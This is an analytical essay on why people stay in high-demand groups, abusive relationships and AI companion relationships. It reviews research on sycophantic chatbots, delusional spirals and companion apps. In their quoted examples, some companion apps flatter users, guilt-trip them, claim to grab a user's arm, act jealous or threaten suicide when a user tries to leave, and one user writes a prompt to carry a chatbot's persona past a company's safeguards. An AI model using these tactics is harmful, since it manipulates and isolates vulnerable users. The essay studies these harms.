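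ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so this small percentage would amount to around 1.2 million people. *The Emotional Implications of the AI Risk Report 2026* gives the same percentage but equates it with 490,000 people, which would be correct only if ChatGPT had about 330 million users. It also describes these people as becoming more dependent over time, which an estimate for a single week can't show.

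OpenAI's figure could be too low or too high. The company can detect only what appears in conversations, so it would miss someone who never mentions that she has stopped seeing her friends. It could also mistake role-play or a passing remark for real attachment. The figure averages over everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people who only want a recipe or a corrected spreadsheet. The rate is probably much higher among the 4% of UK adults who told Kirk and colleagues that they turned to AI every day for company or emotional support.

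## Shaping how doubts are interpreted

A person estimates every term in the rule S + C > A herself, and someone else can influence her estimates. Suppose a member of a high-demand group has a miserable month. It might mean that the group is bad for her, that she is tired, or that she isn't praying enough. If she asks the group's leader which it is, he will be judging a complaint about his own group.

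### How an explanation disposes of a doubt

*Being in-between* (Hadding, Semb and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 11 Swedish former members of groups they considered cults. They recalled people in authority telling them that all their unhappiness was their own fault, because they were evil or did not try hard enough. One had learned to take feeling unwell as a sign of having sinned.

An explanation like this can stop bad experiences from counting as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the member is 80% sure the group is good for her, which is odds of 4 to 1. She expects 20% of months to be miserable in a good group and 60% in a bad one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, says that after a miserable month

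new odds = old odds × (chance of such a month in a good group ÷ chance in a bad group)

The fraction is one third, so two miserable months are enough to make her think the group is probably bad for her. But if the leader convinces her that the misery comes from her own faults and would follow her into any group, a miserable month seems equally likely in a good group and a bad one. The fraction is then 1, and no number of miserable months will change her mind. If he convinces her that misery is a sign of spiritual progress and is twice as likely in a good group, each miserable month makes her more confident that the group is good for her.

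| How she explains a miserable month | Confidence at the start | After one | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group may be bad for her | 80% | 57% | 31% |
| Her own faults caused it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| It is a sign of progress | 80% | 89% | 94% |

A group leader's explanation for a member's doubts may be true. A tutor who tells a medical student that the first year exhausts everyone, for example, is probably right. But the student can check with friends at other medical schools, and the tutor would presumably accept some results, such as failing every exam, as a reason to stop. A member who has lost touch with outsiders can't check what the leader tells her, and if the explanation fits good months and bad ones alike, nothing that happens to her can count against it.

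Former members' accounts show that some leaders do this, but not how many. Hadding and colleagues advertised on Facebook, accepted everyone who replied, and defined a cult as a group that uses coercive control, so their participants could be expected to describe being controlled. One of the 11 participants had left their group 46 years earlier. The study also reports themes regardless of how many participants mentioned them.

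### Language and warnings about outsiders

In his 1961 book on Chinese thought reform, Lifton described the "thought-terminating cliché", a short, memorable phrase that people use to end discussion, as if it settled a complicated question. One of his examples was "bourgeois mentality". People applied this label to anyone who wanted to compare different political ideas, or just to express himself, and then nobody needed to discuss what he had said. Lifton also described "doctrine over person", the demand that people reinterpret their own experience whenever it conflicts with what the group teaches.

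Lifton observed these phrases in use, but his interviews could not show that the phrases themselves stopped anyone from thinking. Prisoners who kept questioning the doctrine faced punishment, so they may have used the phrases to stay safe while still doubting in private. Many people also say "it is what it is" to get out of a dull conversation, without changing their minds.

Hadding and colleagues describe groups that teach members to see the society around them as threatening or judgmental. This teaching lowers alternatives (A) in the rule and discredits any outsider a doubter might turn to for a second opinion. Teaching that people who leave come to ruin raises the exit cost (C) in the member's eyes.

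Shunning can make this second teaching look true. Members hear from people who come back, as Claire did to the Jehovah's Witnesses, but not from those who left and found good jobs and new friends. People who return are more likely to have found life outside hard. Shunning also causes some of the misery that the group predicted. Warnings about the end of the world, like the one behind Joanne's fear that she would die at Armageddon, are even harder to check.

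### Bounded choice

Lalich combined several of these ideas in *Bounded Choice* (2004). She adapted the title from the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people choose sensibly within the limits of what they know. In her account, a charismatic leader and a belief system that promises complete transformation give members a goal, and rules and peer pressure keep them working towards it. Once members have absorbed all this, they judge each decision by the group's standards, including whether to leave, so leaving looks like a personal failure.

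Lalich compared the Democratic Workers Party, her own former group, with Heaven's Gate, a religious group. Members of the Democratic Workers Party treated a comrade's reluctance as a leftover from a middle-class upbringing and corrected it in criticism sessions. The leaders of Heaven's Gate, Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles, taught that a spacecraft would carry members to a higher level of existence, and they expected to board it alive. Nettles's death from cancer in 1985 might have disproved the doctrine, but Applewhite changed it to account for her death, teaching that the body was only a vehicle that a person could leave behind. In March 1997, he and 38 followers killed themselves in a house near San Diego.

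Heaven's Gate is useful evidence because members could walk out, and many had done so over the years. Those who stayed recorded farewell videos, so this evidence doesn't depend on what former members remembered later. In the videos they appear cheerful and say the decision is their own. We would expect them to say this if they were free, but Lalich's theory also predicts that members will feel free, so their statements can't settle whether they were.

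Members' behavior once the group had less control over them is more informative, and it differed between the two groups. Two former members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves within a year of the other members' suicides, although they no longer lived under the group's rules. In the Democratic Workers Party, members began to talk openly about their leader, Marlene Dixon, while she was away in 1985, and they voted to expel her and dissolve the party. If the party had reshaped how they saw everything, a few conversations should not have been enough to end it. Lalich's memory of keeping her own doubts at the back of her mind also suggests that many members could still see the problems but didn't know that others saw them too. Both cases are extreme, and Lalich had been a senior member of one of the groups, so they are more useful as illustrations of her theory than as tests of it.

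### Gaslighting

Even without a doctrine, a partner can shape doubts by disputing the events behind them. The word "gaslighting" comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, in which a husband secretly searches the top floor of the house at night. When he lights the lamps there, the ones downstairs dim, and he lets his wife believe that she is imagining it. In ordinary relationships, a man might deny that he shoved his partner, tell her that she is too sensitive, or insist that she started the argument. If she comes to distrust her memory, she has to rely on his, and an incident can give her a reason to leave only if he agrees that it happened.

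Researchers know about gaslighting mainly from people who say a partner did it to them. Two honest people can remember the same argument differently, and interviewing one of them can't establish who is right or whether the other is lying. It is also unclear how often victims lose confidence in their judgment altogether, since women in some of the studies Di Basilio and colleagues reviewed judged their danger accurately.

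### An AI that takes the user's side

If an AI companion that agrees with everything also agrees with a user about her sister, her boss and her husband, she may come to prefer it as the judge of her quarrels with all of them. It may gain this influence even though it seems to do the opposite of what these leaders and partners do. It has no doctrine, it tells her that her feelings are right, and it would probably agree even if she said that she ought to delete it.

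Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often AI models take the user's side. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, selecting only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and included GPT-4o, so current rates may differ.

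The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants had less at stake. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

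They also trusted the AI that agreed with them more, by 6% to 9% depending on the measure, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as objective, fair or honest. The parallel with a group leader is closest here, because the user thinks she has consulted a neutral party. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, agreement had more effect on participants who considered the adviser objective.

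Their willingness to come back may only reflect high satisfaction (S). The reluctance to apologise matters more. Suppose a woman argues with her sister, asks a chatbot about it, and hears that she did nothing wrong, so she doesn't call to apologise. The next time she is upset, she has one fewer person to talk to. This lowers A and makes her more likely to open the chatbot.

The experiments measured only the start of this sequence. Participants stated their intentions immediately after a single exchange, and the study did not track whether they made up with anyone or used the AI again. The comparison may also overstate the effect of agreement. The study had no neutral AI because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement. Part of the difference could therefore come from the critical AI making people more apologetic. Ibrahim and colleagues did compare a sycophantic AI with a neutral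 one in an experiment with 1,099 people. They found no increase in how much participants blamed the other person after one conversation about a conflict, and no decrease in how much they considered that person's point of view.

There is better evidence that people come to prefer a sycophantic AI as an adviser. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people were still more inclined to take a personal problem to friends and family than to an AI. But the gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, for those who had talked to the sycophantic model than for those who had talked to the neutral one. Feeling understood accounted for much of this difference, but feeling more certain did not. In another of the experiments, people who had a single conversation with the sycophantic model were also more likely to feel they had talked the problem through enough, which gives them less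 reason to raise it with a friend.

In another experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Confiding in an AI may make people more likely to do so again. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes two experiments in which people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. They chose right after the conversation, so the preference might not have lasted until the next day.

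### Delusional spirals

Agreement is more dangerous when the user's idea is a delusion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people. All of them had shown signs of delusional thinking while using chatbots, and they or their families reported that the use had harmed them. The researchers used an AI model to label each message and checked a sample by hand. The model's labels matched the human readers' labels about as often as the readers' labels matched each other.

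More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. One user asked a chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted the text into new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot said the text had caused "emergent behavior" and the user had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding". A user who wondered whether any of this was real could ask the chatbot, but most of the evidence came from the chatbot itself.

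A group leader usually supplies the doctrine, but these users and their chatbots often built theirs together. The user proposed an idea, and the chatbot approved it and added to it. The resulting doctrine could still be as closed to outside correction as any that Lalich described.

Conversations also tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send them. Moore and colleagues had no logs from unharmed users for comparison, so the study can't show that sycophancy was more common in these conversations than in anyone else's. It also can't show how common delusional spirals are, because many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots. *DelusionEval* (2026), a later test of chatbots for such behaviour, argues that general collections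 of chat logs miss vulnerable users and the very long conversations they have.

### Whether a relationship makes AI more persuasive

Leaders and partners explain away the doubts of people who already trust them. If AI companions gain influence in the same way, an AI that someone has talked to for months should be more persuasive than a new one.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the longest experiment on AI persuasion. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared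 with 21 points for the single open conversation.

This is strong evidence against the fear that a chatbot can quietly change its users' politics. It is weaker evidence about relationships. The covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, and most people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so they may have heard few of its arguments. Hiding an aim can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of people chose a sponsored product when the chatbot disclosed that it was promoting some products, compared with 40.7% when it concealed its intent. In the political study, the people in the open conversation had also used a chatbot for eight weeks beforehand. The researchers would have needed another group who had the same conversation on the first day to find out whether those weeks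 made it more persuasive.

Other research suggests that an AI persuades mostly by providing a lot of information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI moved opinions on policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the debaters disappeared. The limits affected more than information, since people also felt less understood, but their ratings of the AI's arguments fell by almost twice as much.

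Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI talked to people about conspiracy theories they believed. Removing its facts and counterarguments made it less persuasive, but telling people in advance that it would try to persuade them did not.

None of this rules out an effect of trust built up over time, because the persuaders in these conversations were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this and note that text messages between friends can be unusually effective. Cheng and colleagues tested something close to rapport by giving some participants a warm, human-like reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. The warmth made no significant difference to whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. But one friendly message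 is very different from a relationship with a companion who knows the user's history.

### Persuading a user to stay

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in these studies have not appeared in real politics. One likely reason is that few people choose to sit through a long argument with a political chatbot. Velez and colleagues similarly argue that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

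An AI companion's user comes to it every day, often to talk about the people she could turn to instead. When she wonders whether she spends too much time with it, she may well ask the companion itself. A voter with doubts about a party also hears from newspapers, relatives and the other party, but the user might not mention the companion to anyone else.

A much smaller effect could also matter. Suppose that S and C add up to 4 for her and A is 4.2, so she is about to stop using the companion. If the companion leads her to value her friends 5% less, A falls to 3.99 and she stays. Someone whose A is 8 would leave anyway. The average effect across all users would therefore be near zero, even if the companion kept everyone who was close to leaving.

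The effect would not have to last, either. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. This fading is a serious limitation for a campaign that gets one conversation with each voter, but a companion that talks to the same person every evening can make its case again before the effect of the last conversation has worn off.

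Some ways of keeping a person talking may not require her to believe anything new. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) points out that when a user says goodbye, a companion can hint at something it hasn't told her yet. This relies on curiosity, which she could feel even in a short conversation with a chatbot she has just met.

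## Pressure at the moment of leaving and afterwards

A man whose partner has left him can phone her to apologise, threaten her, promise to change, or get her parents to persuade her to return. He only has to influence what she does that night or that week, while her plans for living without him are still uncertain, so he doesn't need to change what she has come to believe over years.

### How often people return to abusive partners

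Advice on leaving an abusive partner often includes the number seven. The National Domestic Violence Hotline's *Supporting Someone Who Keeps Returning to An Abusive Relationship*, an American guide for friends and relatives, gives an average of seven returns before a survivor leaves for good. The same organisation's *50 Obstacles to Leaving* gives an average of seven attempts to leave, which is slightly different because a survivor who leaves for good on the seventh attempt has returned six times.

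In January 2015 Jake Kabrud, a research assistant at Boise State University, tried to find the study behind the claim that women leave abusive partners seven times. The websites that repeated it cited no source, so he asked other people. The email thread posted by Bang (2015), *Looking for a source...."Women leave...7 times...." Citation*, shows that researchers and the heads of national organisations joined the search but did not find a study that reported seven. The closest they found was a 1998 book on safety planning, which attributed an average of five to the researcher Lewis Okun. Jacquelyn Campbell, who studies violence against women, had once looked in Okun's work for the figure of seven without finding it, and she had not counted attempts to leave in her own studies.

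Okun (1986), in *Woman Abuse*, studied 300 women in shelters, so even the average of five leaves out women who left once and had somewhere other than a shelter to go. A few women who leave many times can also raise the average. If nine women leave once and a tenth leaves 41 times, the average is five, although none of them left five times.

Estimates of how many women return to an abusive partner depend on whom researchers follow and for how long. At one Michigan shelter, more than 30% of women ended the relationship at the time of their stay, and more than 43% had ended it within two years. Over half had not left for good, as far as researchers could tell from shelter workers and divorce records. Anderson and Saunders (2003) reviewed the research in *Leaving an Abusive Partner* and concluded that many or most abused women eventually leave, often after going back several times.

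An attempt to leave may still help a woman who goes back. In several of the studies that Anderson and Saunders reviewed, women who had separated more often before were more likely to leave. *Factors That Influence Battered Women to Leave Their Abusive Relationships* reports that, among 448 women in Seattle whose abuse had led to police involvement or an application for a protection order, those who had left before were more likely to leave again over nine months. They may have learned something from the first attempt, such as where to stay, or they may have been more determined from the start.

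Some women leave once and never return. Keeling, Smith and Fisher (2016), in *A qualitative study exploring midlife women’s stages of change from domestic violence*, interviewed 15 British women aged 40 to 55, most of whom described leaving as a single, final decision. One of them, Cassie, was packing a suitcase when her partner begged her to stay and said he would change. She pointed out that he hadn't changed, and left. All 15 had used support services, so the study can't show how common this is, even among women their age.

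### Why women went back

The Australian Department of Social Services' *Personal Safety Survey Analytical Paper #2* (2019) uses a 2016 national survey, so it doesn't rely on data from shelters. An estimated 275,000 Australian women had experienced violence from the partner they were living with when surveyed, and 30% of them had separated from him at some point and returned. The Australian Bureau of Statistics counted any break-up followed by a reunion as a separation, even if the couple had kept living together.

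This 30% covers only women whose current partners are violent, so it doesn't measure how likely a woman who leaves is to go back. If 100 women leave violent partners and 40 return, the figure can include only those 40, because the other 60 now have violent former partners. The reasons women gave for returning, of which they could choose several, are more useful.

| Reason for returning | Share of women who returned |
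|---|---|
| Wanted to work things out | 58% |
| Still loved him | 57% |
| He promised to stop the violence | 49% |
| They had resolved their problems | 47% |
| No money or financial support | 12% |
| Shame or embarrassment | 12% |
| Concern for the children | 10% |
| Nowhere else to go | 7% |
| Concern for her own safety | 2.3% |

Women gave love and hope as reasons for returning far more often than money and fear. But 39% of these women had experienced violence only once in the relationship, so many were in a different position from women in shelters, who can return even when they are not at all satisfied with the relationship. Lack of money may also be more of a reason for not leaving than for returning. Among women who had wanted to leave and never had, 25% gave money as the main reason, although that estimate is very uncertain.

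Half of those who returned had received a promise that the violence would stop, but that doesn't show that the promises brought them back. Anderson and Saunders list two studies by the psychologists Strube and Barbour with opposite results. In the first, of 98 women who sought counselling, those whose partners had promised to change were more likely to leave. In the second, which covered 251 women and took other factors into account, those who had received such promises were less likely to leave. A man may make his most earnest promises when he can see that his partner is serious about leaving, so promises could often come before a final departure even if each one made her hesitate.

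### From anger to recanting

Most evidence about what partners say after a separation comes from one person's memory. In *"Meet me at the hill where we used to park"*, Amy Bonomi and colleagues (2011) instead analysed recorded phone calls between 17 men held in a Washington State jail on serious domestic violence charges and the women they were accused of abusing, all of whom recanted.

In the early calls, the couples argued about the assault, and the woman resisted the man's version of it. He then played down what he had done and talked about his suffering, including his health, the conditions in jail and how badly he was coping without her. Her anger began to give way to concern for him. They talked about how much they missed each other and what life apart would be like, and by this stage they often treated him as the victim. He asked her to withdraw her account, and she agreed. Finally,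 they settled on a new version of the assault, blamed the state for keeping them apart, and discussed what she should say and to whom.

When a woman becomes convinced that her partner will fall apart without her, her exit cost (C in the rule S + C > A) rises even if the relationship hasn't improved, because leaving now means hurting somebody she cares about.

Sympathy played a larger part than threats in these calls, whereas many people assume threats are the main reason victims recant. But jails record calls, so a man awaiting trial has good reason not to threaten a witness during one. The study also had no comparison group of women who refused to recant. Their partners may have made the same appeals, in which case something else explains why some women recanted and others didn't. A woman who recants doesn't necessarily go back to her partner, although recanting can remove the charge that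 is keeping him away.

A partner can also put pressure on someone through other people. Socialcaretalk's *Why women couldn’t ‘just leave’ a violent or abusive partner*, a collection of British women's accounts, includes one from Khalida, whose husband had thrown her out at knifepoint. She got a court order against him. He then began phoning her parents, whom he had barely known in 13 years of marriage, to tell them that they were wonderful people and that he had only been angry. They already disapproved of divorce, and reminded her that he hadn't stabbed her. She went back under pressure from them. Her husband had reduced her alternatives (A) without speaking to her, because she could no longer count on the people she had called for help.

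### Violence after separation

Leaving doesn't reliably end the violence, as Fleury and colleagues found when they followed women after a shelter stay. *Navigating Services* reviewed 13 North American studies of mothers who had experienced partner violence. Six of the studies reported that violence continued after separation, including death threats, harassment and stalking, but this count doesn't show what proportion of women face it.

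The best-known evidence on killings comes from *Risk Factors for Femicide in Abusive Relationships* (Campbell et al., 2003), which compared 220 women killed by a partner or former partner with 343 women who had survived abuse. Leaving a highly controlling man after living with him was associated with about nine times the odds of being killed. The comparison can't measure the absolute risk, which is low even for these women, but it supports the common warning that leaving can be dangerous.

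Staying is not necessarily safer in the long run. A man whose partner has moved out has fewer opportunities to hurt her but may have a stronger motive. Women who leave may also have already been in more danger than those who stay. *Does leaving an abusive partner lead to a decline in victimization?* reports that earlier research on whether leaving and finding a new partner reduces later violence was limited and inconclusive.

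Fear can make ordinary hardship after leaving much worse. Yasmin, another of the women in the British collection, escaped a husband who had controlled her movements and attacked her. The council housed her and her three children up 67 stairs with no lift. For weeks she had very little money and was afraid that he would arrive at any minute. She said that this was when the "real abuse" started. A police officer eventually helped her find a refuge. Someone in her position might go back as much because of unsuitable housing and lack of money as because of the threat.

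Few of the Australian women said they had returned out of concern for their own safety, but that figure covers only women who were still with their partner. It leaves out those who had been frightened into returning and later escaped, and no survey can reach women whose partners killed them.

### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

An AI companion can respond when a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and two colleagues first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots by searching conversations for 60 common farewells. Farewells appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. The rate was higher in longer conversations and passed 50% in some of the longest. Most people stop typing without saying goodbye, so an app that responds to farewells reaches only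 a minority of departing users, but that minority includes many of its most engaged users.

The researchers then tested six popular companion apps and collected each app's replies to 200 goodbyes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user. It exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read each reply and decided whether it was manipulative.

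Across the five commercial apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative.

The researchers started a new account or conversation each time, so these rates describe how the apps respond to someone new. On three of the apps, they also picked popular characters at random, and other characters might have behaved differently. The definition of manipulation is broad too. It includes the most common tactic, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, which a polite host might also do. But it also covers messages in which the chatbot says it has grabbed the user's arm and won't let go, which are hard to excuse as politeness.

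To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes. The website then told each participant to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the real apps. Participants could leave at once by pressing a button or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

In a separate study, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app, read one of the same exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows these results alongside how often each tactic appeared in the apps.

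| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages after the goodbye | Seconds after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | n/a | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Claiming to restrain the user physically | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing the user to answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
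| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Suggesting that leaving will hurt the companion | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. All five tested replies kept people longer than the ordinary farewell. The curiosity hook, in which Jessie said she wanted to say one more thing before the user went, had the strongest effect. People who received it sent nearly 16 times as many messages as those who got an ordinary farewell, and stayed about 80 seconds longer.

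### Why people stayed, and for how long

After the conversation, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read the reply, and how interested they had been in continuing for fun. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hook. Anger helped explain why people who received any of the manipulative replies sent more messages and wrote more words. It did not help explain why they stayed longer, probably because angry participants wrote a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect.

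This fits part of the definition of self-reinforcing influence, since people continued for some reason other than expected enjoyment. But participants gave these ratings after they had decided whether to stay, and might have reported more curiosity because they had stayed. A follow-up with 1,160 people gives firmer support. The hook raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment at about 57. The hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. This suggests it doesn't need a bond to work, although 15 minutes is too short to show what a bond of several months would add.

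Some of the effect may come simply from giving people something to answer. The ordinary farewell was a wish for a calm and peaceful day, which leaves little to say in response, whereas "I want to say one more thing" practically requires a reply. A better comparison would have included a harmless question, such as one about weekend plans. If that kept people almost as long, much of the effect would come from ordinary conversation rather than manipulation.

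The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied after the manipulative message. In 75.4% of them, the person restated that they wanted to leave, so many of the extra messages were second attempts to say goodbye. About 43% of people replied politely, 31% carried on out of curiosity and 15% objected, and some did more than one of these. One person, whom Jessie had supposedly seized by the arm, offered to come back after eight that evening. Another told her, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

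The experiment shows that these replies delay people's exit, but not that they bring anyone back. Nobody checked whether participants would have opened Jessie again the next day, and a paid session with a research chatbot would have been a poor test of that. Someone who stays another 80 seconds out of curiosity might return sooner because she enjoyed the story, or might decide the app wastes her time.

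The results suggest that whether pressure makes people want to quit depends on the tactic. Replies in which the companion restrained the user or claimed to be hurt made people much more inclined to quit the app, whereas the curiosity hook and the mild "You're leaving already?" did not. One participant in the main experiment posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, where other participants called their own versions clingy or possessive and compared them to former partners. A company that wanted to keep its users would therefore do best with the curiosity hook, which people hardly seem to resent.

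Two details weaken that conclusion. The people who rated their intention to quit had read about an invented app and had nothing to lose by abandoning it. The hook did no worse than the study's ordinary farewell, but that farewell was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have put people off as well. The researchers argue that replies that pressure people to stay fit legal definitions of manipulative design in the US and the EU, but people are least likely to complain about the tactic that delayed them most.

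### Companions that plead and threaten

Guilt had no measurable effect on people who had known Jessie for 15 minutes, but it might matter more to someone who has confided in a companion for a year, much as the men's suffering mattered to the women on the jail calls. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults, ten of whom were still in it. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories, so the study doesn't rely only on what people remembered.

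Several AI companions asked users to look after them. One woman said good morning to her companion and told him she loved him, and he kept asking whether she really did or was only using him. She swore she did, but he wouldn't believe her. She came to think he might need company more than she did, because he could feel alive only while they were talking. When a male student told his companion he was tired of studying, she replied with her own worries, wondering whether he would stop talking to her once his life improved. He dropped the subject of his studies and asked what was making her anxious.

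Other companions acted jealous. One objected when a woman mentioned her boyfriend, so she began calling him her "boy best friend". Another picked fights with a user and angrily blocked her, and she then had to win him back. She used up her daily free messages during these quarrels and had to pay for more to end them. This is probably the study's clearest case of emotional pressure making money for a company.

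In the most extreme case, a woman's companion on Character.AI insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party because it would attract attention. When she tried to break up with him, he wrote that he would kill himself if she left. The threat frightened her, but she still ended the relationship, and she is now afraid to try another one with an AI. This fits the results on forceful tactics and quitting. Another user had created the character from a book in which he has a mental illness, so the threat may have come from that portrayal rather than from anything the company wanted its companions to say.

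A gentler goodbye had more effect on a woman who had used Replika for support during her exams. She had decided to delete it, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". That relationship ended too. When she logged back in several years later to find material for the study, the companion said it had missed her.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that these products refuse to let users go, and propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's urge to maintain relationships. The interviews show that companions sometimes plead, sulk and threaten, and that some users respond by comforting them. They can't show how often this happens, because the researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their AI relationships, asked them directly about conflicts, and saw only the messages they chose to share. In the two breakups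 described in most detail, the user did leave.

### Notifications

A notification can reach a user who has put the phone away, so it could bring them back, whereas a farewell can only delay someone who is still in the conversation. When the woman with the jealous companion visited her boyfriend's city, her phone showed messages from the companion asking where she was and why she was with someone else. One read, "I could be better." She disliked this, but she was still in the relationship when she spoke to Chen and Hiniker.

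Online dating provides a precedent. Chen and Hiniker describe how some services sent users notices saying that somebody liked them, to get them to come back or subscribe. Match Group, which sent such notices, is now under a permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission that restricts deceptive advertising.

It is not known how often notifications from AI companions bring people back, because a user who opens the app after a notification might have opened it anyway. A company could easily find out by withholding notifications from a random half of its users for a month and counting how many in each half open the app. It could also compare a plain reminder with a message in which the companion says it is lonely. Neither comparison seems to have been made public for AI companions.

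### Deleting and reinstalling

After a user deletes an app, it can no longer send her notifications or pleading messages, although the company may still have her email address. Some people reinstall it anyway. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts about Character.AI that appeared to come from users aged 13 to 17. In 15 of them (4.7%), the writer described quitting and going back.

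Some users had deleted and reinstalled the app many times. One wrote of deleting it "countless times" and always reinstalling it when feeling low. Another, aged 15, felt they should be living their life instead, but often reinstalled it soon after trying to quit. These accounts fit the idea that to stay away, users must get through every bad hour without reinstalling an app that is always available.

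In five posts, teenagers said they still thought about Character.AI after quitting, and one felt they had abandoned their characters. That user felt guilty without needing a companion to say that leaving would hurt it. This is a reason to doubt that banning manipulative farewells would help the most attached users much, although it might spare them some distress as they leave.

The 4.7% is not a relapse rate. Namvarpour and colleagues found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit", so their sample consisted of people who already worried about their use. Someone who deleted the app and never missed it had little reason to write about it. But a teenager could have gone back five times and not mentioned it in the one post the researchers read. To find the rate, researchers would have to follow everyone who deletes the app in a given week and count how many have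 reinstalled it a month or a year later. Companies could use their records to measure this for users who return to the same account.

In the posts, teenagers also gave reasons for using Character.AI less, few of which involved resisting temptation. In 18 posts, they said they had new friends, a relationship or other things to do. One had stopped role-playing with a bot after getting a boyfriend. In 17 posts, they complained that new filters had made the conversations dull, and one user gave up when the app began to block even hugs. Under the rule, the first group's alternatives had improved, while the second group's satisfaction had fallen. Several in the second group still missed the old version, and some teenagers in other posts had looked for it on other apps.

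## How retention tactics arise without anyone planning them

A group can become hard to leave without anyone intending it. Imagine two groups that each recruit 20 people a year. One meets on weekday evenings and loses 40% of its members every year. The other loses only 20%, because it happens to meet on Friday and Saturday nights, when members would otherwise see friends outside it. A group stops growing once it loses as many people as it recruits, so

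eventual size = yearly recruits ÷ share of members who leave each year

The weekday group levels off at 50 members and the weekend group at 100. The larger group finds it easier to pay its rent and get through a bad year. When some of its members start a branch in another town, they meet at weekends too, out of habit. After a few decades, most of the surviving branches may meet at weekends, although the founder chose those nights only because the hall was free.

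Retention tactics can arise through natural selection among groups. This works only if groups differ in their practices, the differences affect how long the groups last, and new groups copy old ones. For example, a group that keeps its members through one leader's charm may leave little for new groups to copy when the leader dies.

Selection favours anything that widens a member's margin for staying (S + C − A), including good music and kind company, so a commune's long survival doesn't show that it trapped anyone. Because of selection, a leader's sincerity is also a poor guide to what a practice does. He may believe that the weekend meetings are for prayer and never notice that members lose friends because of them.

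One person can pick up a tactic in much the same way. If a man wept on the phone the last time his partner left, and she came back, he is more likely to weep the next time she leaves, perhaps without thinking of it as a tactic.

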